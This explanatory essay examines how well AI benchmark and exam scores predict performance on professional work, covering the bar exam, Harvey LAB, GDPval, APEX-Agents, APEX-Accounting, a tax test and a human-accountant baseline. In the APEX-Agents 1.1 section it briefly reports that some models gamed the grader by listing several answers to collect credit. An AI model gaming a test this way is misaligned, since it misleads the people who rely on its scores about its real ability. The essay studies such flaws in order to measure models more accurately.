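Checking matters partly because a reliable checker can discard failed attempts before anyone has to read them. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, 300 tries give it a 95% chance of at least one success. A mathematician with a reliable checker sees only the proof that works, but an expert without one has to read up to 300 papers to find the good one. The same low success rate can therefore make a model look brilliant or useless, depending on whether its work can be reliably checked.

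The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the Jacobian counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force, so being easy to check did not by itself make it easy to find. Models also succeed on problems that a single example cannot settle. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, looked at the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

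Epoch AI's test fits poorly with the simplest version of the explanation, because the models had a numerical score to improve and still failed. That score was slow to obtain and partly random, so the models could pursue changes that had scored well by luck, whereas retrying a false proof doesn't make it true. But Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that agents working on a measurable safety problem found a method that beat ideas from experienced researchers, so a noisy score can't be a complete barrier. The two tests also set different standards, since Epoch AI compared its models with an invention that had already proved successful.

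The agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study also failed to benefit from fairly good criticism. It could have a second model review its drafts, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims when it should have started again. The reviewer may be less discerning than this suggests, however, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have judged them correctly.

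Easy checking thus seems to explain a good part of the difference. Research also requires choosing a worthwhile question and abandoning a bad approach, which probably explains some of the rest. An exam item requires neither, because its writer has already chosen the question and made sure that an answer exists. People still do much of this work in AI companies. *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 30 November 2026, reports that models now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

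## Do exam scores carry over to law, accounting and other office work?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. The report places that score at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, and GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th.

### The bar exam

A percentile depends on who else took the exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a re-analysis by Eric Martínez, who pointed out that the 90th percentile came from a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates have already failed the exam in July, and they score well below candidates in general. If July candidates averaged half a standard deviation higher (an invented figure), a score at the 90th percentile in February would be at about the 78th in July.

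Martínez confirmed that GPT-4 answered 75.66% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, or 68% after correction for guessing among four options. The inflated claim was about how many people it had outscored.

The multiple-choice questions are only one part of the bar exam, and *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), an earlier test of GPT-3.5, notes that nobody can pass on that part alone. Candidates also write essays and do practical tasks such as drafting a memo. *Caveat Lector* (2024) calls GPT-4's performance impressive partly because the exam includes this written work, but argues that passing once reveals little about how a model would handle real legal problems. Even the practical tasks supply the facts and legal materials, much as written cases in medical exams supply the facts. Among licensed lawyers in Nevada, exam scores had little to do with how effective the lawyers were rated.

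### Legal work from a client's files

Newer tests give the model a set of documents and an assignment. Harvey, a company that makes AI agents for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in 2026. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes how practising lawyers broke real client matters into 1,749 tasks that a partner might give an associate. The model must find the relevant documents and produce finished work, such as a memo or a marked-up contract. Another model checks the work against a rubric.

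A task counts as passed only if the work meets every criterion. An example task in LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. The rule is strict because a memo that catches eight out of ten risks isn't 80% useful if one missed risk can ruin a deal.

In November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses 120 unpublished LAB tasks. It met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks, because passing a task requires meeting all its criteria. LAB averages about 57 criteria per task, and a model that met each one independently with probability 0.963 would pass 0.963⁵⁷ of tasks, or about 12%. Gemini probably passed more than that because its mistakes cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others.

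With so many criteria, small faults in the test also have large effects. If the grading model wrongly failed 1% of satisfied criteria at random, flawless work would pass only 56% of the time. Harvey has since removed 17 impossible criteria from the unpublished tasks. If each was in a different task, 14% of the 120 tasks had been impossible to pass. Earlier results, such as the 14.2% for Claude Fable 5 in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), are therefore not comparable with newer ones.

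A model with a 27% pass rate could still be useful to a law firm if a lawyer checks every memo, because a draft that meets 96% of the criteria could save hours. Without that check, about three in four memos would go out with at least one fault, and the pass rate doesn't show whether the fault is minor, such as a missing date, or serious, such as an overlooked lawsuit.

### How testers build office work

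OpenAI's *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into its 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

Other experts in the same occupation graded a public subset of 220 tasks by comparing the model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. In 2025, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. The graders could sometimes guess the source from the style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's work occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

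*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers. Teams of bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers acted out 33 invented projects for five to ten days each. They sent emails, did research and wrote reports, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that a model could complete only by using those files. Each task had about four criteria, and the model's work had to meet all of them. The model could take at most 250 steps.

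Vidgen and colleagues ran a check that few benchmarks include. They had experts who hadn't seen the tasks attempt 96 of them from scratch. The tasks took 1.37 hours on average, less than the 1.70 hours that experts had estimated, and 10% of them had minor problems.

Mercor worked with Ramp, a finance software company, on *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a set of 160 month-end bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies. The model has to find an average of 7.5 files per task, and some of them contain deliberate contradictions. In one example, a law firm has wrongly recorded $23,500 of fees as an expense rather than an asset. The score is the average share of criteria met, so a partly correct answer earns some credit. The model may use up to 500 steps and five million tokens.

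Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. These became 1,490 tasks, which span 55 fields and often require specialist software. Where possible, a program compares the model's file with the expert's. One task is to rebuild an existing computer game. This qualifies, while "design a game" would not, because a program can check whether the new version behaves like the old one.

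### Why the scores differ so much

The table shows the best recent score on each test. The scores for GDPval and the two APEX tests come from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a page of current results. The tax test is a recent one by Surge AI.

| Test | What earns credit | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval (Mercor's run) | Comparison with a professional's work, in OpenAI's original version | 88.3% |
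| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Meeting every criterion | 84.2% |
| APEX-Accounting | Each criterion met | 71.5% |
| Harvey LAB | Meeting every criterion | 27.1% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Meeting at least 95% of the criteria | 10.8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tasks (June 2026) | A full pass | Under 10% |

Much of the range comes from the scoring rules. APEX-Agents and LAB both require a model to meet every criterion, but LAB tasks have far more criteria. A model that meets 96.3% of criteria would pass 86% of tasks with four criteria but, as calculated above, only 12% of tasks with 57.

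Selecting tasks that models fail also lowers scores, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam. Benchek and colleagues chose their invented companies partly because three leading models scored poorly on the tasks.

Which model scores higher also depends on the budget. When Benchek and colleagues limited models to about $1 per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2%. At $50 per task, Fable led with 55.2% to Muse Spark's roughly 52%. Buyers with tight and loose budgets should therefore choose different models, so they can't rely on the same leaderboard.

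Changes to a test can also raise scores. The best model passed 24.0% of APEX-Agents tasks in January 2026, and the best now passes 84.2%, but Mercor revised the benchmark in between. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that some models had been giving several answers when the task called for one. This raised their scores because the grading model checked only whether the right answer was included. The new version gives such responses no credit. It also has only 240 tasks, with clearer instructions in the files, and they say the clearer instructions raised scores overall. Models have certainly improved since January, but by less than the 60-point rise suggests.

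### Twelve accountants

Most of these tests lack a human score, so it is hard to tell whether a score of 70% is poor or excellent. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a study in which Mercor paid 12 licensed accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, to do simplified versions of four APEX-Accounting tasks. The accountants had to find the right figures in a company's files and produce a table of results.

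The accountants averaged about 37%, and the best reached about 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. It cost $0.21 per criterion met, compared with $10.35 for an accountant on the median wage. Mercor had planned to measure how much models help accountants, but dropped the idea because the models working alone left no room for improvement.

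This is strong evidence that current models beat junior accountants at searching files and following detailed instructions under these conditions. It is weaker evidence about accounting as a job. The 20 perfect attempts cover only four scenarios. The tasks were originally written to defeat models. Their requirements built on one another, so one overlooked number could ruin a score, and the task writers had expected juniors to average only 30%. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company, and the study didn't test how well anyone deals with clients.

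Passing a professional exam did not ensure a high score on the tasks in Barton's study. All 12 accountants were licensed, which requires passing the CPA exam, but they averaged 37%. Models had also been doing well on such exams for years. Benchek and colleagues cite a 2023 result in which GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four accounting certification exams. Its successor, GPT-4o, scored close to zero on Barton's tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 reached about 69%.

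An examiner could not have predicted from GPT-4's 85% in 2023 that a later version, GPT-4o, would score near zero on these tasks, or that other models would complete them perfectly by 2026. GPT-4o may have known the accounting but been unable to work through a folder of files, in which case its work would have been as useless to an employer as if it had not known the accounting.

### A correct answer that leaves something out

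Surge AI's tax test also requires something that exam questions rarely do. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The model correctly told her that both dates qualify.

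But Anna stops qualifying around the end of August 2027. If the sale is delayed past then, she could face a large, unexpected tax bill. OpenAI's Astra did not mention the deadline in any of five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it in all five. Both models would have correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the two dates.

The test has 50 assignments with 1,789 files, and many contain problems that the client hasn't noticed. One company believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log lists crews in five states. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest pass rate, at 10.8%. As with LAB, the low score is partly due to a strict threshold, though requiring 95% of the criteria is more lenient than requiring all of them.

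Mercor and Surge AI both sell to AI developers. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* advertises training data and practice environments and lists the top five AI labs as users, and Surge AI sells datasets and access to experts. A test that models fail suggests developers need more of what these firms sell. The firms therefore have a reason to make tests hard, but no obvious reason to publish the accountant study, which left the models no room to improve. Barton reports that Mercor considered withholding it because people might misread it.

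### The same models on both kinds of test

Several current models have scores on both multiple-choice tests and professional tasks. In the table, the first three columns of scores are from Mercor, the LAB scores from Vals AI and the tax scores from Surge AI.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | GDPval | Harvey LAB | DAYJOB: Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | – | 88.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
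| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.0% | – | 86.6% | – | 9.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 96.2% | 86.7% | 7.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 95.2% | 86.5% | 10.4% | 10.8% |

All four models do very well on multiple choice, but their scores on professional work range from 7% to 88%. The table can't show whether models with higher exam scores also do better on professional work, because the exam scores hardly differ.

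Two models with nearly equal GPQA scores can differ widely in bookkeeping. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.9% on GPQA in Mercor's tests, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the original APEX-Accounting, GPT-5.6 Sol met 51.5% of the criteria and Gemini met about 32%. Gemini was one of the three models that Benchek and colleagues used to select hard tasks, which may have lowered its score. But Claude Opus 4.8 was another, and it still met 48.0%.

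A higher GPQA score also doesn't always mean better performance on office work. Gemini 3 Pro scored six points higher than GPT-5 on GPQA, but the two scored almost the same on APEX-Agents in January (18.4% and 18.3%). Gemini was better at the legal tasks and GPT-5 at the banking ones.

GPT-5's scores fall as the tasks become less like an exam. In *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025), it scored 67.0% on written tasks for bankers, consultants, lawyers and doctors that need only a single reply. On APEX-Agents, where it had to find the information in a project's files, it met 32.9% of the criteria. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching the files, because the tasks differ in other ways and the APEX-Agents writers could use GPT-5's attempts to make their tasks harder.

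None of these comparisons directly tests whether exam scores carry over to work, and nobody appears to have published such a test for law or accounting. To separate knowledge of the subject from general ability, a test would need to give many models an exam and a set of work assignments on the same subject, plus an unrelated exam for comparison.

### Whether the tests measure the job

A test of professional work is useful as a criterion only if it resembles what the profession does. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compares agent benchmarks with a US government catalogue of work activities. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports the results. GDPval covers the most activities, at 47.8%, and all the benchmarks together cover 56.5%. Agents' Last Exam was partly an attempt to fill such gaps. Sun and colleagues found that 13 of their 55 fields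 had not been tested by any of 16 earlier benchmarks.

APEX-Agents and GDPval also cover only part of the work in each occupation. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 lawyers, consultants and financial analysts, who spent only 47% of their time on core activities and the rest on work such as meetings, communication and administration. APEX-Agents draws its tasks from the core activities, and GDPval leaves out work that depends on talking to other people. Neither lets a model ask the client to clarify a request. Patwardhan and colleagues found in an experiment that models did worse when the request gave less context.

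Graders don't always agree on what good work is. In GDPval, two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader agreed with the experts on 66%. Graders agree much more when they use rubrics. In APEX-Accounting, three accounting experts gave the same verdict on 89.2% of 1,687 rubric criteria, and the grading model matched the majority verdict 97.1% of the time.

A rubric produces that agreement by replacing the question of whether the work is good with many smaller, easier questions, which can miss part of what makes it good. APEX-Accounting's criteria cover only what the prompt asks for, so Anna's adviser would lose no points for leaving out the deadline. GDPval's experts could have taken that omission into account, but they might have disagreed about how much it mattered.

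A strict score can be too low even when the grading is mostly accurate. Benchek and colleagues report that no model got more than 2.6% of accounting tasks fully right in all eight attempts, and conclude that models can't yet close a company's books unsupervised. But the grading model wrongly failed 21 of the 820 criteria that experts considered met. If those errors were independent, a flawless answer to a task with 13.7 criteria would pass 70% of the time, and eight flawless answers would all pass only 6% of the time. The errors probably cluster on unclear criteria, which would make the problem smaller. The conclusion still looks right for the models of July 2026, since every model failed every attempt on 58% of the tasks, but the 2.6% score understates their reliability.

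The models' mistakes are better evidence for this than the pass rate is. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failures by the three best models, and software trouble caused none of them. In most, the model found the right documents but then reasoned incorrectly. Claude Fable 5, for example, released $15,000 of restricted charity money because it mistook a programme director's report for the donor's written permission, an error an accountant might make despite knowing the rule.

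Training can make these tests less reliable, as it does exams. Mercor published all the APEX-Agents tasks in January, with their rubrics and reference answers, so later models may have trained on them. It has kept its accounting tasks private, but the best score on them still rose from 56.4% in July to 71.5%. Mercor has also cut that test from 160 tasks to 100, however, and models may have practised on similar tasks that it sells. Such practice could teach real bookkeeping or only the habits of Mercor's task writers. A new test written by someone else would help to distinguish the two.

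Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that building ever more complex benchmarks, such as GDPval, is a fundamentally flawed way to predict the automation of jobs. That seems right for whole jobs, because the tests leave out so much of the work. For a particular task, though, a realistic trial is still much better evidence than an exam. A firm can improve on the public tests by giving a model last year's files and comparing its work with the staff's work and the errors auditors later found.
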